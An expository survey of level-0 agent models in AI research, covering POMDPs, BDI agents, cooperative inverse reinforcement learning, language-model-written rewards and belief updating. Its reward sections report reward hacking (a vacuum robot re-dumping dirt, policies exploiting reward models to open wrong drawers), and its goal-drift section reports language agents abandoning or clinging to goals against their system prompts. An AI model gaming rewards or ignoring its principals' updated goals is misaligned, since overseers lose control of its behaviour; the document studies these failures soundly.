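# Level-0 agent models: language agents and robots that plan without modelling other minds

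## What a level-0 agent model is

A level-0 agent model describes an agent's goals, its beliefs about the world, how it expects the world to change and how it chooses its actions. It leaves out the minds of other agents. Researchers use the term when studying language models, the neural networks that produce text by predicting the next word, and the systems built around them. These systems include language agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as a web search or a click, and reads the results. They also include embodied agents, which sense and act through a real or simulated body.

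*Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) explains the term with a robot that receives the command "give me a cup". The robot's goal is to find the cup as quickly as possible. It can sense only the objects around it, so it has to rely on a belief about where the cup could be. It also needs a world model to work out how to reach the likely places by the shortest path without hitting anything. The robot uses its goal, belief and world model to plan a course of action.

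Hu and Shu define each of these components in general terms:

- **Goal and reward.** The goal defines a reward function, a score that guides what the agent does. The score sometimes includes the cost of acting, such as time or energy.
- **Belief.** An agent that observes only part of the world has incomplete information about its state, and forms a belief about what the true state could be.
- **World model.** This is the agent's means of predicting the next state from the current state and an action. It may be wrong: the place where we imagine a basketball will land may not be where it lands.
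- **Planning.** The agent simulates ahead with its world model and searches for actions that maximise its reward or reach its goal.

They call this a minimum definition of an agent model and distinguish two levels of use. At level-0, the model represents how an agent pursues its own goal in a physical setting, as the cup robot does. At level-1, an observer uses the model to understand another agent. For example, an observer who watches a person search a room may infer what object the person wants and where the person thinks it is. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The observer in effect holds a level-0 model of the person, so the same description can serve as a design for a robot or an explanation of another agent's behaviour.

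### The systems that Hu and Shu named

Hu and Shu pointed to six works that use language models to build level-0 agent models. Three concern embodied agents. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which controls a mobile robot in a kitchen. A language model scores each of the robot's skills by how useful it would be as the next step in carrying out a person's instruction. A second learned function scores how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores and repeats. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write plans for household tasks such as making breakfast, and matched each step to the closest action that a simulated home allows. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and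 colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to choose the next action from the goal, the history and the current observation.

None of the three has all four components as separate parts. SayCan estimates whether a skill will succeed but does not predict the resulting state. Li and colleagues' network takes in the history directly and keeps no separate belief. Huang and colleagues' planner works from a task name and a worked example, with no observation of the home. Hu and Shu remarked that they knew of little work that used a language model as a separate belief module.

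The three works on language agents fit less closely. *Mind2Web* (2023) includes a working agent, MindAct, in which a small language model filters the elements of a web page and a larger one picks an action and one of the remaining elements. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a framework for classifying agents by their memory, available actions and decision procedure, rather than a single system. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model, in predicting text, sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote it. That sounds closer to level-1 by Hu and Shu's definitions. The citation makes more sense as support for the general idea that text prediction supplies raw material for simulating an agent.

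### The same parts in formal terms

Decision theory has a more exact notation for an agent like the cup robot: the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, as Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, noted when they proposed it as a formal basis for planning in AI. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, write it as a tuple of six elements:

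POMDP = ⟨S, A, T, Ω, O, R⟩

| Element | Meaning | For the cup robot | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, states | The ways the world could be | Where the robot and the cup are | What beliefs are about |
| A, actions | What the agent can do | Drive, open a cupboard, grasp | The options for planning |
| T(s, a, s′), transition function | Probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Whether a grasp lifts the cup | World model |
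| Ω, observations | What the agent can sense | Camera images | Input to belief |
| O(s′, a, o), observation function | Probability of sensing o when action a has led to state s′ | Whether the camera detects a cup in view | Links sensing to belief |
| R(s, a), reward function | A number for each state and action | A gain for delivering the cup, a small cost per move | Goal and reward |

The tuple does not include belief or planning. The belief state, b, is a probability distribution over S that the agent revises after each action and observation. Planning means solving the POMDP by finding a rule that maps each belief state to the best action. A common criterion for "best" is the expected sum of discounted rewards, E(Σ γᵗ rₜ), where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add the belief state and the optimality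 criterion OC to the agent's side of the tuple and call the result the agent's *type*: ⟨b, A, Ω, T, O, R, OC⟩. This type is the nearest formal counterpart to Hu and Shu's agent model.

The match is not perfect, because Hu and Shu separate the world model in the agent's mind from the world itself, while the POMDP notation has a single T. If the robot's T differs from how the kitchen works, a plan can be optimal by the robot's calculations and still fail. Work on language agents also does not always separate T from O. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the past interaction and the current action, for example the screen that will follow a tap on a phone. Such a model has no explicit state between actions and observations.

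### Where the noise rule comes from

So far the robot has been alone in the kitchen. Hu and Shu's definition of a level-0 agent has no component for other minds, and they do not specify how the agent should handle anyone else who is there.

The rule that other agents' actions count as noise comes from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, who extended the POMDP to settings with several agents. In their interactive POMDP, an agent can hold beliefs about models of the other agents as well as about the physical world. They build these beliefs up from level 0. A 0-level belief is a probability distribution over physical states only, so a 0-level type is an ordinary POMDP. They add in a footnote that its transition, observation and reward functions (T, O and R) include the other agent's actions as noise. For instance, if a housemate sometimes moves the cup, the robot's transition function gives cups some chance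 of changing place. A first-level belief covers both physical states and 0-level models of the other agent.

Hu and Shu cite Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi for recursive reasoning at higher levels, but do not include the noise rule in their own definition. An agent can therefore be level-0 in Hu and Shu's sense without following that rule. For example, in a robot's world model, every cup might stay where it was last seen. That robot makes no allowance for the housemate, even as a source of chance events, but it still has a goal, a belief, a world model and a plan.

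### Level numbers in other literatures

Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, gives the level numbers a different meaning. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) describes the field's level-k model, in which a level-0 player does not model the other players. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In most of this literature, level-0 players choose at random, with equal probability for every action. Economists have conventionally held that level-0 players exist only in the minds of higher-level players, as a starting point for their reasoning.

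*Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) disputes this. It replaces the random choice with a weighting of simple features, such as whether an action offers the best possible payoff or the best worst case. This improved predictions of human play in all three models it tested. This richer level-0 player still follows a simple rule, whereas Hu and Shu's robot searches ahead for the best plan.

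Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, start counting one step lower. Their ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP) framework builds on Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's and ranks agents by "depth of mentalising". An agent of depth −1 treats others' actions as part of the environment, and typically reacts to what has just happened without looking ahead. An agent of depth 0 already models its opponent separately from the environment and infers the opponent's preferences from its actions. An agent of depth 1 also reasons about the opponent's beliefs.

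| Scheme | Lowest agent | Next agent up |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Shu | Level-0: plans from its own goal, belief and world model | Level-1: explains another agent by its goals and beliefs |
| Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi | 0-level type: solves a POMDP with others' actions as noise | Level 1: holds beliefs about 0-level models of the other agent |
| Level-k model, as in Wright and Leyton-Brown | Level-0: follows a nonstrategic rule, usually random choice | Level-1: best response to level-0 players |
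| Alon and colleagues | Depth −1: reacts, with others as part of the environment | Depth 0: infers the opponent's preferences |

An agent of depth 0 in the last row is thus closer to Hu and Shu's level-1 than to their level-0, although it does not infer beliefs. Some newer work does not number the levels. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, distinguishes physical world models from mental ones and argues that mental models need their own branch of research.

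Wright and Leyton-Brown also raise a difficulty for any definition based on what a description leaves out. A decision rule may not mention other agents' beliefs, but there may be an equivalent way of writing it that does. They therefore define strategic behaviour by what the agent does. Its choices must sometimes change when only the other players' payoffs change, and they must also show some concern for its own payoffs. They prove that a rule which first reduces each outcome of a game to a single number cannot be strategic in this sense. The same difficulty applies to language agents, because the language model inside one may have learned to represent other minds even if the programmer included no module for doing so.

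From here on, a level-0 agent model is an agent model that doesn't represent other agents' goals, beliefs or plans. A level-1 agent model explains or predicts another agent's behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs or plans to it. "Folding in" refers to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's noise rule, which is one way for a level-0 agent to handle the presence of other agents. A partner model is anything an agent represents about the agent it works with, however slight. A robot that keeps a tally of how often its housemate moves the cup has a partner model but remains at level-0, because the tally doesn't represent the housemate's goals or beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, however, call such a tally a "subintentional" model and count an agent with beliefs about such models as first-level.

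### Comparison with belief-desire-intention agents

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is an older design with similar parts. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, developed it for software, including an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Beliefs hold the system's information about its environment, desires hold its objectives, and intentions hold its currently chosen course of action. Rao and Georgeff show how to derive all three from a decision tree, with the probabilities going into the beliefs, the payoffs into the desires and the best path into the intentions. So far, a BDI agent looks much like a POMDP agent.

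BDI adds commitment to the chosen plan. The wind can change while an air-traffic system is still calculating a landing sequence, or while an aircraft is flying to meet its landing time. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, but this takes time, and conditions may change again during the calculation. A conventional program would carry out its original plan regardless. To balance these approaches, Rao and Georgeff made the current plan part of the agent's stored state, with a condition for dropping it.

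The condition for abandoning a plan can vary. Suppose the cup robot has set off for a cupboard. If it is *blindly committed*, it rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with the trip. A *single-minded* robot turns back once it believes the cupboard is empty. An *open-minded* one would also turn back if the person no longer wanted a cup. Hu and Shu's definition includes planning but no rule for keeping or abandoning a plan. SayCan, for example, rescores its skills after every step and has no stored plan to abandon.

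BDI agents also tend to get their plans differently. In most implementations, the plans are sequences of actions fixed in advance, according to Agiollo and Omicini's *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), whereas Hu and Shu have the agent search through simulated outcomes. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) combines the two approaches. Some BDI agents may be level-0, but Agiollo and Omicini include knowledge about other agents among the beliefs a BDI agent can have, and an agent with beliefs about what its partner wants is not level-0.

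## How the agent is given its goals and rewards

The cup robot is told "give me a cup", but a planner needs a way to compare outcomes. An *instruction* is what a person tells the agent, usually in words. A *goal* is a state of the world that counts as success. A *reward function* scores every state and action, so it can also rank outcomes that fall short of success.

### One command in three forms

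An agent might be told to "clear the table" after two people have had coffee. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, includes such a task, *clearing_table_after_coffee-0*, which begins with two mugs on a kitchen counter, one of them full. The goal below comes from that task, but the numbers in the reward function are invented.

| Form | "Clear the table" |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Clear the table." |
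| Goal, as conditions a computer can check | No mug contains coffee. Mug 1 is inside the dishwasher. Mug 2 is inside the dishwasher. |
| Reward function | +10 when all three conditions first hold, −0.1 for each action |

BEHAVIOR's designers write these goals in BDDL, a language for expressing household tasks as logical conditions. According to the documentation from StanfordVL, the Stanford group that maintains BDDL, the simulator checks the goal at every step, and the definition specifies only the state to reach, not how to reach it. A robot that poured the coffee onto the floor and then loaded the dishwasher would still succeed, because no condition covers the floor.

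The reward function adds a preference between plans. A plan of 40 actions earns 10 − 4 = 6, and a plan of 60 actions earns 4, so a robot that can carry both mugs in one trip will do so. If each action reduced the reward by 0.3, the shorter plan would earn −2, and the robot would do best to leave the mugs where they are.

Rewards can also go wrong in less obvious ways. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

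### Rewards written by a language model

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. The mug reward would be hard to learn from, because an untrained robot would almost never earn the +10 by loading both mugs by accident. Designers usually add partial credit for steps such as gripping a mug, but getting this right takes a lot of trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners considered their own rewards suboptimal.

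Eureka gives this work to a language model, GPT-4, in a loop:

1. The program sends GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, which shows the available variables, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in simulation on each candidate that runs.
4. A fitness function, which the benchmark's designers wrote, scores each policy on the actual task.
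5. The program summarises in text how each part of the best reward changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this *reward reflection*.
6. GPT-4 receives the best reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions. The search lasts five rounds.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's draft added a rotation term to a term for the distance between fingertips and object. The distance term grew as the fingertips moved away, and a revision made it shrink instead. Other revisions added a penalty for spinning the object too fast and gave each part a weight:

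R = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × speed penalty

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that it outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since their breakdown shows Eureka matching or beating the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. Removing the feedback, called reward reflection, lowered the average score on one group of nine tasks by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32.

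The search takes a lot of computation. Five rounds of 16 candidates can mean 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) proposes a less computationally demanding loop, in which a language model rewrites the robot's controller after each trial, though peak performance is somewhat lower. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey, describes DrEureka, an extension of the original method in which the language model also chooses how widely to vary the simulator's physics, so that a walking policy works on a real robot without further training. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar loop to robot navigation.

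In each of Eureka's 29 benchmark tasks, the fitness function already defines success, so GPT-4 does not choose the goal. Eureka searches for a reward that makes success easier to learn. For "clear the table", someone would still have to write the three conditions about the mugs.

### Reward models that score video

Reward code needs variables such as the position of each mug. A simulator supplies them, but a real kitchen usually does not, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. The main alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and returns a score for success or progress. Most of the recent ones start from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

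Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, asked 22 such models to rate 2,831 robot episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is built for robotics, was off by 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used both models, and a human judge, to train a real robot arm on two tasks:

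| Source of reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the ranking agrees with the accuracy scores. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, went further by training a model on over a million robot and human recordings, including failures, to estimate progress and pick the better of two attempts. With its rewards, a robot arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, while it reached 55% with a smaller RoboReward model. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object.

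Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures changed little. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

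The explanation lies in what training compares. In the kind of training that Luo and colleagues analyse, which penalises large departures from the original policy, the best new policy follows a simple rule:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the policy. Most early attempts achieve almost nothing and score low. An attempt that opens the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores well above them, and such attempts become more common along with real successes. The usual accuracy check doesn't detect this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Luo and colleagues largely fixed the problem by rescoring each attempt on images edited to show every object the instruction didn't name in its starting place.

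General-purpose models can also change their scores when an instruction is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept each robot video fixed and reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. In one case, the instruction "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a version that began with "After picking radish" led to scores at opposite ends of the scale. When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result, three of the general models gave over half of the videos both a failing and a passing score. The two RoboReward models did this for 9% and 11% of the videos. The general models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may be more consistent.

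Progress is hard to label. Liang and colleagues label frame *t* of a successful demonstration of *T* frames as *t/T* complete, which counts elapsed time as progress. If the robot drops a mug halfway through and picks it up again, the label keeps rising during the fall. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released 3,156 recordings with the mistakes marked and trained a model on progress labels that fall during a mistake and rise during recovery. The model tracked progress more accurately than an earlier method, SARM, but they tested it on only two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles.

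### Goals held as text

A language agent usually gets its goal as text in the prompt and has no reward function to consult while it works. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, then the user's instruction, then a growing record of the agent's actions and their results. The language model reads all of this at each step and generates the next action as text, so the goal affects behaviour only by influencing what the model generates.

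On long tasks the record becomes very large. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a coding model that averaged 8 million tokens (pieces of words) and 154 turns per problem. A model cannot read that much at once, and its performance tends to fall well before it reaches its limit. Agent programs therefore use *compaction*, which replaces the record with a summary or a selection from it. The model then receives only the compacted version (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

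*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. A household agent with the same tendency might retain an instruction to clear the table but lose the added request to leave the candles.

An agent can also depart from a goal that is still in its prompt. Arike and colleagues called this *goal drift* in *Technical Report* (2025) and found it in every agent they tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, repeated the work with newer models in a simulated stock-trading job. The system prompt told each agent to maximise profit, while messages during the task urged it to cut emissions. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had them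 take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

Part of the drift came from an unclear goal. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. But an unclear goal doesn't explain the result of another test, in which Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. In a POMDP, the reward function R is a separate component that the agent's past actions don't change. A language agent has no such component, and its goal is in the same text as its past actions.

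### When the instruction is incomplete

An agent can follow its goal exactly and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a woman says "clear the table" while she is still eating. BEHAVIOR's *clearing_table_after_dinner-0* has a suitable set of conditions: the chicken and spinach go from the plate into a plastic box, the boxes go into the refrigerator, and the plate ends up in or next to the sink. The definition includes no person, so a robot that applied it here would succeed by taking the food off her plate. A reward that also penalized each moment spent waiting would give the robot a reason to hurry.

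A level-0 agent takes the instruction as a fixed target, but it can still ask a question when the target is unclear. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robots refrain from acting when they should. One request is to move "the bottle" when there are two, and the right response is to ask which one. *CIRRA* (2026) builds such questions into a household robot. A language model checks whether each action in the instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills and has a clear location. If not, the robot offers the user a list of options instead of trying to infer the answer.

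Asking the user can work well. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a robot had to return some coffee cups to where they "originally were". It failed when its question got a fixed automatic reply, and succeeded when a user told it that the cups belonged in the kitchen. But a check on the wording of "clear the table" may find nothing wrong, because the doubt comes from the fork in the woman's hand. The instruction could pass both of CIRRA's tests if there is one table and the robot has one skill for clearing it.

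An assistant that models the speaker treats the instruction as evidence of what she wants. It might begin with two possibilities, each with a probability of 50%: she wants everything gone now, or she wants the rest of the table cleared while she finishes. Then she takes another bite. Say she would do this 10% of the time in the first case and 80% of the time in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second becomes

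(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

The robot starts with the serving dishes and leaves her plate. A level-0 agent treats the same bite only as a small change in the amount of chicken.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a formal game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. They note that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward it infers. If it learns that a person wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

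CIRL has two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, which it revises as it watches her act. Because they share a reward, she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants, and it has a reason to learn.

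Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with a game in which a human makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she favours staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that interprets her choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

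They prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible values of θ. The robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The reduced problem can still be very large, because its number of actions grows exponentially with the size of Θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) set an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Only the human can see which design is the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does.

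An assistant can infer a person's goal without treating the person as a fellow player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast CIRL with earlier work by Fern and colleagues, which treats the human as part of the environment and the human's goal as a hidden part of the state. Such an assistant doesn't model why the person might teach it, but it isn't level-0, because it still represents what someone else wants.

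### Preferences written into the goal

A well-written goal can include many human preferences without any model of a person. BEHAVIOR's dinner task, for example, has the robot save the leftovers and lets it put the plate in or beside the sink. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine.

Eureka offers some evidence for the reply. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward. The new runner was a little slower but had a safer, more stable gait, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the original. The revised reward included the person's preferences, and the runner didn't need a model of that person.

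The same approach could partly fix the dinner-table problem. A designer could add a condition that the robot may not move a plate while someone is seated in front of it and has used a fork in the last five minutes. This condition refers only to visible behaviour, so the robot remains level-0. Common knowledge can supply many such rules. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, includes requests that people can easily complete because they know about kitchen safety.

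The rule fails when the same behaviour can mean different things. One diner puts down her fork for ten minutes to tell a story but wants to finish her meal. Another is still picking at his food but would like the plate gone so he can open his laptop. The designer can add a condition for each case if someone thinks of it beforehand. The designer also needs foresight with CIRL, since the robot can't infer a preference that is missing from Θ. But the designer only has to list the possible preferences, and the robot can work out at the table which one applies.

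## How the agent forms and updates beliefs

The cup robot cannot see through cupboard doors, so it has to act on its belief state b, the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world.

### Prediction and correction

The agent revises its belief in two steps after each action. It first predicts how the action has changed the world. The predicted probability of a new state s′ adds up all the ways of getting there from the old states:

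b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

It then corrects the prediction with what it observes:

b′(s′) = η × O(s′, a, o) × b̄(s′)

Here O is the probability of the observation if the new state is s′, and η is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The correction is Bayes' rule, which the assistant at the dinner table also used.

Suppose the robot closes its gripper on a cup, and such grasps succeed 80% of the time (all the numbers in this example are invented). Prediction gives a probability of 0.8 that the robot is holding the cup. A touch sensor then reports an empty gripper. The sensor does this 10% of the time when the gripper holds a cup and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The corrected probability is

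(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 1/3

so the robot has probably missed and should look again. If it skipped the correction, it would stay at 0.8 and might carry nothing to the table. If it skipped the prediction, it would start from its belief before the grasp, when it was certain that the gripper was empty. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so no sensor report could then convince it that it had the cup. This mistake is easy to make. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, acknowledge that an earlier version of their own algorithm left out the prediction step.

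The agent can discard its old observations once it has updated its belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that the belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, which means it summarises the initial belief and the whole history without losing anything needed to choose the best action.

### The tiger game

A standard example has two states. A player faces two closed doors, with a prize behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can open either door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the tiger's door 85% of the time.

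The player starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door. After a growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and after a second growl from the left it becomes

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. When the player opens a door, the game hides the tiger again at random, and the prediction step returns the belief to 0.5.

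If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. Listening gives −1, so opening the door is better only when p is above 0.9.

| Growls heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
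| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A single growl correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time, but that isn't enough to act on, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the prize.

The threshold of 0.9 applies when the player has one action left. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that listening then provides no useful information, since the player can't act on the result. It is only the safest way to finish. Listening is more valuable with two actions left. Suppose the player has heard one growl from the left. There is a 74.5% chance that the next growl will also come from the left, which would make opening the right door worth 6.7. Otherwise, the player's belief returns to 0.5, and the best final action is to listen again. Listening now and then choosing the better action is worth about 3.7 on average, including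 the penalty for listening now, compared with −6.5 for opening the right door immediately. A later section adds a second player, who may open a door between growls.

### Actions taken to learn something

Listening earns the player nothing directly but helps them make a better choice later. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call an action *epistemic* if it mainly reduces uncertainty about the current state and *pragmatic* if it mainly advances the goal. Opening a door in the tiger game is pragmatic. Some actions do both, as when the cup robot opens the cupboard it thinks most likely to contain the cup.

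In a POMDP, epistemic actions belong to the same set A as all other actions, and a planner that looks far enough ahead will gather information whenever doing so raises its expected reward. Most language agents don't do this calculation. Many choose an action by simulating what will happen, and Kumar and colleagues argue that simulation alone can hide the need to look first. Their example is a car that is about to change lanes without knowing whether another car is in its blind spot. A simulator may produce futures in which the lane is clear, and the car then moves over when another car is there. If the agent could query its own knowledge of the blind spot, it would find that it doesn't know whether the lane is clear, and could check.

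Running more simulations would help, but perhaps not enough. If there is a 5% chance that a car is in the blind spot, ten independent simulations will all show a clear lane about 60% of the time. When the simulated futures differ, the reason may be uncertainty about the present or chance events still to come, and checking the blind spot only reduces uncertainty about the present.

### Three ways for a language agent to hold beliefs

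In 2023, Hu and Shu suggested using a language model to update beliefs in a separate module, as others had already done for planning and rewards. Researchers have since built many such modules. Kumar and colleagues list Statler, QuBE, StateAct and ABBEL, from 2024 and 2025, which keep a compact text or structured record of the current state. Most of these records hold a single best estimate, but BeliefMem, from 2026, keeps several competing conclusions with a probability for each.

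There are three main options for how an agent holds its beliefs. In the tiger game, after growls from the left, the left and the right, they might look like this:

| Form of belief | What the language model reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Every action and observation so far | Listened, growl left. Listened, growl left. Listened, growl right. |
| Written summary | A text that the model revises after each step | The tiger is probably on the left. |
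| Explicit distribution | Probabilities that a separate program calculates | Left 0.85, right 0.15 |

A model that works from the raw history has to figure out the current state again at every step. ReAct, a widely used design, does this, and its history also includes the short reasoning that the model writes before each action.

### Whether the raw history is enough

The belief state is calculated from the history, so a model that reads the full history has at least as much information as one that reads only the belief. This is a good argument that an agent needs only its full history. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept that the history contains the information, but object that a language model responds to the text of the history, and many different texts can imply the same belief. In the tiger game, the growls left, left, right and the growls right, left, left both give a probability of 0.85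 for the left door. An agent that acts on its belief will treat the two sequences identically, but a language model might give more weight to the latest growl or be influenced by its own earlier reasoning. Jeung and colleagues found a similar problem with reward models, whose scores changed when an instruction was reworded.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that the belief state is the smallest sufficient summary of the agent's history. Any other summary that the agent can update step by step, and that predicts states and observations equally well, must contain enough information to recover the belief. A raw history also contains extra information that can only distract the agent. They planned to measure how much the agent's actions differ when different histories lead to the same belief, but their runs of the tiger game produced no suitable pairs of histories.

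In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied a more basic failure of agents that rely on the raw history. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, an agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find one. They call this *observational neglect* and report that it was the main failure in unsuccessful runs, for both prompted and trained agents.

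They collected 100 such cases and measured the agents' beliefs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the key is in the box. The measure works as follows:

1. The question goes at the end of the agent's history, and the researchers record how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" as its next word.
2. They subtract the preference that the model shows for the same question with no history, to remove any bias from the wording.
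3. They give the result a positive sign if it agrees with the true state and a negative sign if it doesn't.

Before the relevant action, the agents had no strong belief either way. After acting but before seeing the result, they had a strong, incorrect belief. The result moved this belief only slightly towards the truth, and on average it stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. In terms of the two-step update, the agents predicted confidently and then corrected too little, like a robot that still believes it is holding the cup after its sensor detects an empty gripper.

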